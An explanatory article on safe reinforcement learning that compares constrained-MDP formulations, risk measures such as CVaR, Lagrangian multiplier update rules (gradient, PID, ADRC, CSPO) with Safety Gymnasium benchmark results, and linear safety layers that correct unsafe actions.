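# Safe reinforcement learning: elaborate network architectures versus simpler risk-regularised methods

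## Constrained reinforcement learning and the two ways to make it safer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that usually gives a probability for each action in a given state. The total reward over a run of the task is called the return, and training adjusts the policy to make the average return as high as possible.

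Safe reinforcement learning requires an agent to earn its return without doing harm along the way. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics among the fields that need it. Researchers have taken two approaches. One adds components to the agent, such as layers that correct its actions, extra networks that estimate danger, or backup policies that take over when something goes wrong. The other keeps the agent's architecture and changes its objective, using a penalty or a measure of risk. The second approach is easier to build, but experiments are needed to tell whether it is less safe or earns a lower return, and the answer depends a good deal on how "safe" is defined.

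### A reward and a separate cost

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A CMDP adds a cost, a second number that the environment returns at every step. In the simplest case the cost is 1 if the agent has just done something unsafe and 0 if it has not. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, and call one run of the task from start to finish an episode. The problem is then

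$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is the policy, J_R its expected return, J_C its expected total cost per episode, and d the cost limit, which a person has to choose. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem in this per-episode form. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

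Many papers multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. Discounting is mostly a convenience, but it changes what a cost limit means. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 1,000 without discounting and about 100 with γ = 0.99. A limit of 25 is therefore far stricter when costs are not discounted.

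Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to keep the cost separate from the reward instead of subtracting a penalty for harm. First, a designer who combines them must choose a weight for harm, and nobody can compute the right weight from the safety requirement before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed weight does not account for harm done during training, even if the final policy is safe. The first reason is stronger. The second also applies to constraints, since the CMDP only specifies which finished policies are acceptable, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that by itself it offers no way to keep an agent within the limit during training.

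Someone must also write the cost function. If it omits a kind of harm, an agent can respect the limit and still be dangerous, so critics object that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward function, and conjecture that cost functions will carry over better from task to task. For example, a rule against striking humans matters whatever the robot is building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the agent must infer both the cost function and the limit. Most methods compared on benchmarks assume that both are given.

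### Actors, critics and three training algorithms

In modern systems the policy is a neural network called the actor. A second network, the critic, predicts the total future reward from a given state, or from a given state and action. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable if it led to less. A cost critic similarly predicts future cost, which represents harm.

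These networks can be very small. In the single-agent experiments in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each had two hidden layers of 64 units, or of 256 units for the more complicated walking robots. The plain agent has an actor, a reward critic and at most one cost critic of this kind, and it can serve as the baseline for the elaborate designs.

Three general-purpose algorithms serve as the base for most safe methods. None of them takes any account of cost.

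Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) improves a policy in steps, keeping each new version close to the last so that a single bad update cannot ruin the policy. It does this by solving a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient and hard to apply to large tasks.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), gets a similar effect from ordinary gradient steps by clipping the objective. Ji and colleagues used a clipping value of 0.2, so the objective stops increasing once a good action is 1.2 times as probable as it was under the old policy.

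Soft actor-critic (SAC) encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the reward for choosing actions more randomly. It also reuses past experience across many updates, whereas PPO and TRPO collect new experience for each round of updates.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers from the years 2017 to 2022 and concluded that the field had no general definition of risk. Four meanings of safety matter most for comparing methods, and a small example keeps them apart. Suppose that in each episode an agent can take one of three routes:

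| Route | Return | Cost of an episode | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 in 95% of episodes, 100 in 5% | 5 | 50 |
| B | 8 | always 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Low expected cost.** The CMDP uses this meaning of safety. The mean cost of route A is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5, the same as route B's. With a cost limit of 5, both are acceptable, so the agent should take A, which returns more, despite the catastrophe in one episode out of twenty. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a CMDP gives only statistical guarantees. The average cost over many episodes stays below the limit, but any single episode may exceed it.

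When the limit drops to 4, the best policy is to choose between routes at random, taking A in 80% of episodes and C in the rest, for a mean cost of 4 and a return of 9.2. Altman had shown that an optimal policy for a CMDP may have to randomise in this way. The best policy never uses route B, because A has the same mean cost and returns 2 more. For the same reason, no limit or penalty on mean cost, however strict, can make an agent prefer B to A.

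Most people would nonetheless hesitate over A because of its rare bad episodes, and there are two common ways to express this concern mathematically. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some threshold. If costs above 50 may occur in at most 1% of episodes, A is ruled out, since its cost exceeds 50 in 5% of them. But a chance constraint only counts the bad episodes, so it would treat A the same if the rare cost were 10,000 instead of 100.

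Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the losses into account. It is the average of the worst given share of outcomes. If α is that share, and q(u) is the cost that marks off the worst share u of episodes, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\,du .$$

Of the worst 10% of episodes on route A, half cost 100 and half cost nothing, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.1 = 50. Every episode on route B costs 5, so its CVaR is 5. A limit of 5 on CVaR therefore excludes A and leaves B as the best choice, whereas A was the best choice under the same limit on the mean.

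The CVaR depends on the choice of the share α. For route A, it is 100 over the worst 5% of episodes, 50 over the worst 10%, 10 over the worst half, and 5 over all episodes, where it equals the mean. A smaller α makes the criterion more cautious, but the agent needs more experience to estimate it because it depends on rarer events.

Some limits, called hard constraints, must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot's joints, the distance between vehicles, and the altitude of a drone as examples. Too much torque can break a machine the first time it occurs. Soft constraints need only hold on average, or add a penalty when broken. Under a hard constraint that counts any cost as a violation, only route C qualifies, and the agent has to accept a return of 6.

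A CMDP can in principle express this too. When costs cannot be negative, a limit of d = 0 on the mean requires the cost to be zero in practically every episode, because no episode can offset the cost of another. But training only brings the mean near its limit, and a mean cost of 0.1 can result from a cost of 100 in one episode out of a thousand. Kushwaha and colleagues note that learning to satisfy hard constraints is difficult and that designers often enforce them from outside, for instance with a safety filter that checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

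**Safety during training.** The first three meanings apply to a finished policy, but an agent that learns by trial and error also does harm while it learns. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reserve "exploration risk" for bad outcomes in situations the agent has not tried often enough to know, and point out that, unlike other risks, it can disappear as the agent learns more. For example, an agent that takes Route A twenty times has a 36% chance of never meeting the cost of 100, and may conclude that the route is harmless. If it has only its own experience to learn from, it must incur that cost to find out otherwise.

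Ray and colleagues propose measuring this kind of safety by the cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared directly with the limit. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the cost rate must stay at or below 0.025. They admit that a run that swings between harmless and disastrous episodes can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

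How much this fourth meaning matters depends on where the agent trains. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and most agents learn mainly or wholly in simulation. Ray and colleagues expected that to change as researchers turned to problems too complex to simulate well, such as those involving people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced their work, gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

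### The Safety Gymnasium tasks

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to measure progress on constrained reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt and enlarged it in 2023 as Safety Gymnasium. A robot has to do a job in a cluttered space while avoiding things that incur a cost. The robots range from Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, through wheeled vehicles to four-legged walkers such as Ant and Doggo. In the Goal task the robot goes to a marked spot, in Button it presses the button that is lit up, in Push it moves a box to a target, and in Circle it earns reward by running round a circle that is partly out of bounds. The obstacles include hazards (circles on the floor that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, and moving objects called gremlins.

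Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal* describes a task in which the robot earns a reward at each step in proportion to how much closer it has come to the goal, and a bonus when it gets there. The goal then moves to a new place, and the episode continues until step 1,000. Level 1 has eight hazards and a single vase that carries no cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which carry a cost. The positions of the objects are random, so the robot cannot succeed by memorising a path and must rely on its sensors, which include sixteen distance readings each for the goal, the hazards and the vases.

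A second group, the velocity tasks, has no obstacles. A simulated animal or humanoid earns more reward the faster it runs, and each time step above a speed limit adds 1 to the safety cost. Reward and safety conflict directly in these tasks, whereas a skilful robot in the navigation tasks can often steer around the obstacles.

Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 throughout. Where each unsafe step costs 1, this allows 25 unsafe steps per episode. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, went well past the limit in their tests. With the Point robot on Goal, its average cost was 48 on level 1 and 159 on level 2, although its return was about 26 on both. With the Ant robot on the velocity task, its cost was 944. Good performance therefore does not imply safety, and a method that reports costs near 25 has kept them well below what plain PPO incurs on these tasks.

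The figures in these tables are average episode costs over several seeds (independent training runs that differ only in their random numbers). They measure safety in the first of the four meanings. Routes A and B would receive the same safety score, and A would have the higher return. A method designed to avoid rare disasters may therefore look worse in such a table than one that ignores them, unless the experimenters also report the tail of the distribution. The tasks are also simulated, and Ji and colleagues warn that results from their simulator may not transfer to complex safety-critical applications.

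### Structured and risk-regularised methods

A structured method adds network components for safety beyond the actor, the reward critic and one cost critic. One example is a safety layer, the final stage of the policy network, which replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Other examples are a second policy trained only to escape danger and a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next so that the agent can test its plans before acting. These components are most promising for the third and fourth meanings of safety because they can intervene at a particular step, even before training has finished. But they can intervene only as well as they predict danger, and in many designs the system has to learn to predict it.

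A risk-regularised method keeps the ordinary networks and adds to the objective a weighted term that grows with risk or violation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\cdot \mathrm{Risk}(\pi).$$

The weight λ sets how much return the agent should give up to reduce risk by one unit. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues write the risk-sensitive objective in the same form, as expected return minus a preference parameter times a measure of risk, which may be the mean cost, the probability of a violation, the variance, or CVaR. With the mean cost, the agent will always prefer route A to route B, but with CVaR it can prefer B. The choice of risk term therefore determines what the agent treats as safe, and it does not require a larger network as long as the agent can estimate the term from the episodes it has already collected.

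Ray and colleagues object to risk measures that apply to a single reward because they mix up how well the agent does its job with how safe it is. For example, traffic can make a delivery robot's returns vary without making the robot dangerous. This objection is much weaker when the risk measure applies to a separate cost. Their objection to fixed weights is harder to answer, since a designer who adds a CVaR penalty still has to find a value of λ by trial and error.

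The two families overlap, and counting networks does not always tell them apart. Some risk objectives need extra networks. To estimate the CVaR of future cost from each state, and not just over whole episodes, an agent must predict the distribution of that cost, whereas an ordinary cost critic predicts only its mean. This requires a larger critic or several critics, so a method with a risk objective can still have much of the complexity of a structured design. The update rule can also add complexity. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an extension of TRPO, uses ordinary networks but calculates a new penalty coefficient from scratch at every update, so it needs more computation than its architecture suggests.

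The Lagrangian method, the most common baseline in the field, lies between elaborate architectures and simple risk-regularised methods. Like a risk-regularised method, its objective is return minus a weighted cost, and the only network it adds is a single cost critic. But a second learning process adjusts the weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, during training. λ rises while the agent exceeds the cost limit and falls while the agent stays below it. This makes the method more elaborate than a plain penalty but simpler than a world model, so a claim that "simple methods do as well" can mean different things depending on whether the Lagrangian method is counted as the simple method or the elaborate one.

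## The Lagrangian method, the usual baseline

The Lagrangian method requires few changes to an ordinary agent, yet it was competitive with CPO in Ray and colleagues' original tests, so new methods are usually expected to beat it. Most of its problems come from setting the multiplier λ.

### From a constraint to a price

The Lagrangian replaces the constraint of the CMDP, J_C(π) ≤ d, with a charge for exceeding the limit:

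$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

To see how this relates to the original problem, fix a policy and suppose that an adversary picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the adversary can drive L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R. So the policy that does best against this adversary is the solution of the CMDP. Lagrangian methods reverse the order and solve

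$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The advantage is that the inner problem has no constraint, so any standard algorithm can work on it, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a given λ, the agent maximises J_R − λJ_C and can ignore λd, which is the same for every policy.

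In the three-route example with d = 5, route A scores 10 − λ(5 − 5) = 10, route B scores 8, and route C scores 6 − λ(0 − 5) = 6 + 5λ. A is best when λ is below 0.8 and C is best when it is above, so as λ rises past 0.8 the agent switches from A to C and its expected cost drops from 5 to 0. The agent never chooses B, which has the same mean cost as A and so scores 2 less at every λ.

The figure of 0.8 is the return gained per unit of added cost, since moving from C to A raises the return by 4 and the cost by 5. The Pareto frontier plots the best achievable return against the cost, and its slope at any point is this same ratio for a small move along the curve. A given λ leads the agent to the part of the frontier where the slope equals λ. If the frontier is nearly straight, as it is between C and A, a tiny change in λ moves the agent a long way along it.

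### The training loop

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives pseudocode for a variant of PPO-Lag, the standard Lagrangian version of PPO. Removing one extra term turns the variant into PPO-Lag. Without that term, a round of training has four steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. In their experiments a round lasts 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of a navigation task.
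2. The program compares what followed each action with the critics' predictions. The differences are the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C. The program then fits both critics to the new data.
3. The program updates the actor for several passes over the data, making actions more probable if their combined advantage A_R − λA_C is positive and less probable if it is negative. It stops early if the policy has moved too far from the old one.
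4. The program compares the average episode cost with d and adjusts λ.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, so its combined advantage is 3 − 2λ. With λ = 1 the combined advantage is 1, and the actor learns to take the action more often. With λ = 2 it is −1, and the actor learns to avoid the action. The Lagrangian method uses the same λ for every state, although some structured methods train a network to set a separate multiplier for each state.

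Implementations usually rescale the combined objective so that a high λ does not cause overly large updates. Spoor and colleagues weight the reward gradient by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gradient by λ/(1 + λ). They also rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 gives return and cost equal influence on any task.

Belouadah and colleagues start λ at 0.001, so the agent begins as nearly plain PPO and only becomes cautious after exceeding the limit for a while. The method does not try to keep early training safe. They train for 10 million steps, which allows about 500 updates for λ to settle.

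### Why the multiplier oscillates

The simplest rule for step 4 raises λ in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big]_+ .$$

Here k counts the rounds, η is a step size, and the subscript + means that a negative result becomes zero. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 adds 0.2 to λ. The rule is called the gradient update because J_C − d is, up to sign, the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to λ.

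Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, observe that λ under this rule equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations. Control engineers call such a rule an integral controller, and it is well known for causing oscillation. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, when no further reduction is needed. The cost therefore drops well below the limit. λ then falls round by round until it is too small, and the cost climbs again.

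A rough model makes the point exactly. Let x be the violation J_C − d, let λ* be the multiplier that would hold the cost steady at the limit, and suppose that the cost falls at a rate b(λ − λ*). Since λ itself changes at the rate ηx,

$$\dot x=-b(\lambda-\lambda^*),\quad \dot\lambda=\eta x\quad\Rightarrow\quad \ddot x=-b\eta\,x ,$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction. A smaller η slows the swings but does not stop them.

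Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy in 2020, the PID update, which sets λ from three quantities:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[K_P\,x_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big]_+ .$$

The proportional term x_k is the current violation. The integral term I_k is the running sum of violations, kept from going below zero, and serves as the gradient update. The derivative term ∂_k is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. In the spring model, the proportional term adds −bK_P ẋ to the right-hand side, which acts as friction and makes the swings die out. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the limit.

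The designer now has to choose three gains (K_P, K_I and K_D) instead of one step size, and gains that work on one task may fail on another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with PPO, the PID update did better than the gradient update when a simulated racing car had to reach a goal. It did worse when the same car had to push a box: 71% of training episodes exceeded the limit with the PID update, compared with 58% with the gradient update.

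### Faster corrections: ADRC and CSPO

Zhang and colleagues borrow a technique called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It lumps together everything that moves the cost for unknown reasons, such as noise and the continual changes in the policy, estimates this "disturbance" from recent costs, and compensates for it. Their update is

$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)(J_C-r)+(k_d+\omega)(\dot J_C-\dot r)+\omega k_p\!\int (J_C-r)\,dt-\ddot r .$$

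This update has the proportional, integral and derivative terms of PID, and Zhang and colleagues prove that PID is a special case of it. It differs from standard PID in two ways. The target r starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d, so that λ does not rise sharply in response to the large violations of early training. All three gains depend on ω, the speed of the disturbance estimator, and the program calculates a safe lower bound for ω from the history of costs.

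The largest reported reductions are 74% in the share of training episodes that exceed the limit, 89% in the size of the violations, and 67% in average cost. With PPO on the racing car's Goal task, over five seeds and with a limit of 25, the share of episodes over the limit was 81% for the gradient update, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. Average cost during training was 54, 49 and 30 respectively, so ADRC was a large improvement but still exceeded the limit. With DDPG as the base algorithm, the shares on the same task were 71%, 72% and 68%, and differences that small could be due to chance. On a few Ant tasks, where violations were already rare, ADRC did slightly worse than the older rules.

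These figures describe safety during training. A smaller test of finished policies, on a swimming robot with a speed limit, gave a different result. With PPO, PID had a return of 30.1 at an average cost of 22.4, and ADRC had 29.4 at 16.8. Both average costs are within the limit of 25, so PID did marginally better by the standard of a CMDP. But 28% of PID's episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 14% of ADRC's, which matters a good deal to anyone who cares about single episodes.

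ADRC also needs tuning. When Zhang and colleagues varied k_p between 0.01 and 1 on the racing car's Goal task, the share of episodes over the limit ranged from 20% to 70%. Their PID baseline did worse than all of these settings, at 79%, but they ran it with only one set of gains.

Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), from Belouadah and colleagues, leaves the gradient update alone and adds a correction that acts at once. Write g for the violation and ∇g for its gradient with respect to the actor's parameters θ. If g changes roughly linearly near the current policy, the smallest change of parameters that brings the cost back to the limit is

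$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g .$$

CSPO aims for a fraction α of this step. The result is equivalent to using a larger multiplier while the agent is over the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{[g]_+}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the cost responds sharply to the parameters, ‖∇g‖ is large and the correction is gentle, which avoids overshooting. If the cost barely responds, the correction is strong. Once the agent is back within the limit the extra term vanishes, so it does not change which policies solve the constrained problem. The method needs no new network, only one more gradient calculation per round.

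Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and a limit of 25. After a violation on the Point robot's Goal task, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds to return within the limit, compared with 6.5 for PID and 7.1 for PPO-Lag. On the Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, CSPO took 2.3 rounds, PID 9.5 and PPO-Lag 20.7. CSPO did not always have fewer violations, however. On the Point robot's Button task it had 104 to PPO-Lag's 83, although its violations were shorter.

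CSPO's final returns were also good, but not on every task. On PointGoal it had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at 22.0 for PPO-Lag. But APPO, an earlier method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, came close with 23.1 at 24.3. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, CSPO's return of 2,008 was far below PID's 2,798 and the 2,871 of FOCOPS, a first-order method that projects its updates. All three kept costs within the limit. CSPO also benefited from tuning α, which was set to 0.3 on the navigation tasks and 0.85 on the speed-limit tasks. A schedule that sets α automatically controlled costs about as well but did not consistently achieve higher returns than a well-chosen fixed value.

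### Eight tasks at two cost limits

Papers that propose an update rule usually test it at one cost limit. Spoor and colleagues (first posted October 2025, revised under the present title March 2026) tested how well existing rules work and did not propose a new one. They trained PPO on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks: Circle, Goal, Button and Push at level 1 with the Point robot, and the velocity tasks with Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. On each task, they first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the frontier between return and cost. They used this map to estimate the best fixed multiplier λ* for two cost limits, then compared it with the gradient and PID updates at the same limits. Each setting had 10 seeds of 35 million steps, for 2,480 runs in all.

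The frontiers had quite different shapes. On Circle, return rose steeply until cost reached about 20 and hardly at all beyond that, so a limit of 10 is demanding, while a limit of 100 reduces return very little. On Button, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, it was steep up to a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again. A true frontier cannot steepen like this, because an agent could do at least as well by choosing at random between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one. The Hopper curve probably shows what PPO learned rather than what was achievable.

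The best multiplier varied even more. At a limit of 25, it was 0.73 on Push, 2.31 on Goal and 4.33 on Button. Lowering the limit to 10 roughly doubled the value on Goal, to 4.67, while on Hopper, with a limit of 400, it was only 0.07. These differences remain after the rescaling that makes λ = 1 mean the same thing on every task, so a good λ for one task can't be reused on another, or even on the same task with a different limit.

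The table gives some of the results as average return / average cost over the last 5% of training.

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
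| PointPush1 | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| AntVelocity | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| AntVelocity | 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

Spoor and colleagues choose as best the method with the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. The gradient update was best in seven of the sixteen settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit on average. The fixed multiplier and the gradient update exceeded it by only about half a unit, less than one standard deviation across seeds, but PID exceeded it by almost six. The best method often changed with the limit. On Push, for example, only the gradient update stayed within a limit of 10, and only PID stayed within a limit of 25. A paper that tests only at 25, as many do, could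 easily report the opposite ranking from one that tests at 10.

The results for PID need some caution because they reflect the settings as much as the update rule. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and the derivative term switched off, which they describe as the most common choice in practice. Those gains look too small for PointGoal1 at a limit of 10. If the cost stays 20 above the limit, the integral term adds 0.002 to λ per round, so λ would take over 1,800 rounds to rise from its starting value of 1 to the 4.67 that the task needs, and the whole run had about 1,750. This would explain why PID ended at a cost of 27.5, not much lower than when its limit was 25. Belouadah and colleagues, with smaller networks and shorter training, found the reverse problem on PointGoal, where their PID agent kept its cost at 25.1 but had a return of only 6.4.

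The fixed multiplier λ* is also an imperfect benchmark. Spoor and colleagues read it off a smoothed curve, and on Circle the value chosen for a cost limit of 25 produced a cost of 4.8. On Ant, the standard deviation of the return across seeds was 6,697, so at least one run must have failed badly. Where cost changes steeply with λ, a small error in λ moves the agent to the wrong end of the frontier, as in the jump from A to C.

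### Why training misses a limit that theory can meet

Reversing the order of the minimum and the maximum could change the answer. For any λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the best return within the limit, and the difference that remains after choosing the best λ is the duality gap. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that this gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning, assuming that some policy stays strictly within the limit.

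In the three-route example with a limit of 4, route A scores 10 − λ and route C scores 6 + 4λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 0.8, where both equal 9.2. The best policy that chooses between A and C at random also returns 9.2, so there is no gap. If the agent had to settle on a single route, the best return within the limit would be 6, and the gap would be 3.2.

The theorem guarantees that some λ gives the right value, but not that the agent's policy at the end of training respects the limit. At λ = 0.8, A, C and every mixture of the two score 9.2, so the objective does not favour the mixture whose cost is 4. Suppose that the agent always takes the best route for the current λ, that η = 0.1, and that λ starts at 0.85. The agent takes C, and λ drops to 0.45. It then takes A for four rounds while λ climbs back to 0.85, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over the cycle is 4, as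 the theory predicts, but the policy has a cost of 5 in four rounds out of five. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment will therefore probably leave a policy that breaks the limit.

Real agents also fail to find the best policy for each λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the effect of this. Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian for a given λ, and D* the lowest value of D. After K updates, the best λ so far satisfies

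$$D(\lambda_{\text{best}})-D^*\;\le\;\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^*)^2}{2\eta K}+\frac{\eta\,(B+(1-\gamma)d)^2}{2(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\varepsilon_k ,$$

where B is the largest cost of a single step and ε_k is the amount by which the actor falls short of the best policy in round k. More updates shrink the first term and a smaller step size shrinks the second, but only better policy training shrinks the third. The bound is too loose to predict anything: with B = 1, γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.035, the second term alone is at least 175, several times the return on PointGoal1. It is useful because it separates the sources of error.

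The third term is hard to control because λ keeps changing the problem the actor has to solve. On a simulated car with a cost limit of 10, Chen and colleagues found that an actor learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 with λ fixed at 1, but worse with λ fixed at 5. They therefore reduce the rate as λ grows, and report more stable training on four tasks, with results at least as good as with constant rates. Their derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the actor's parameters, which they admit is generally false in reinforcement learning.

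The updates to λ are also noisy, because the program has to estimate J_C from the average cost over a batch of episodes. This estimate is least reliable for rare, severe costs, which are the ones that matter most. On route A, 36% of batches of 20 episodes contain no cost, 38% have an average cost of exactly 5, and 26% average 10 or more. With a limit of 5, λ would fall after the batches with no cost and rise after those that average 10 or more, even though the policy is exactly at its limit throughout.

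Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. In the simplified model that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a large enough margin keeps the cost below d from some point on. But the margin can also greatly reduce return. On PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 brought the gradient update's average cost down to 9.1 and cut its return from 22.8 to 6.6.

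## Layers and filters that correct unsafe actions

The Lagrangian method penalises unsafe actions but does not prevent the agent from taking them. Safety layers and filters can prevent them if they correctly predict the outcome of each action. These methods differ mainly in what the designer must know to make that prediction and in what they can guarantee.

### The linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a safety layer for machines such as the cooling units of data centres, where a temperature must stay below a threshold at all times and responds smoothly to the controls. Write c for the current value of such a safety signal (a physical reading, and not the cost of a CMDP), C for its threshold, and a for the action, a list of control settings. The layer predicts the next reading as

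$$c_{\text{next}}\approx c+g\cdot a .$$

Here g is a vector that a small neural network computes from the current state. Each entry of g is the rise in the signal per unit of the corresponding control. The layer then solves a small optimisation problem, which is to find the safe action nearest to the proposed one:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a'}\tfrac12\lVert a'-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g\cdot a'\le C .$$

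If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, it stays as it is. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies on the boundary, where c + g·a* = C, and the shortest way to the boundary runs along g. So a* = a − μg for some positive number μ. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives c + g·a − μ(g·g) = C, and therefore μ = (g·a + c − C)/(g·g). One formula covers both cases:

$$a^*=a-\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{g\cdot a+c-C}{g\cdot g}\Big)\,g .$$

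If g = (2, 0), a = (1, 0.5), c = 0.5 and C = 1, the predicted reading is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is 1.5 above the limit. Dividing this excess by g·g = 4 gives μ = 0.375, so the corrected action is (1, 0.5) − 0.375 × (2, 0) = (0.25, 0.5), for which the predicted reading is exactly 1. The second control has no effect on the signal, so the layer does not change it. CSPO applies the same formula to a policy's parameters after a bad round of training, rather than to a single action before the agent takes it.

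With several signals, the formula still gives the nearest safe action as long as only one constraint binds at a time. This assumption is reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

The designer needs only records of single steps, not the machine's equations of motion. Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and found that a network with ten hidden units was large enough. Variety in the data mattered more than the accuracy of the network's predictions. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the predictions improved but the safety layer worked less well.

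In return, the designer gets a guarantee that covers only the predicted reading. The real reading can differ, and the layer predicts only one step ahead, which is too late for a vehicle already moving fast towards a wall. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the thresholds slightly inside the true limits. In a corridor 1 unit wide, for example, the layer began to act 0.05 units from each wall.

The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. The base algorithm was DDPG, whose actor outputs a single action instead of probabilities. With the layer, DDPG had no violations on any task with any of the ten seeds. This count excludes the episodes of random actions, which ended early whenever the agent crossed a limit.

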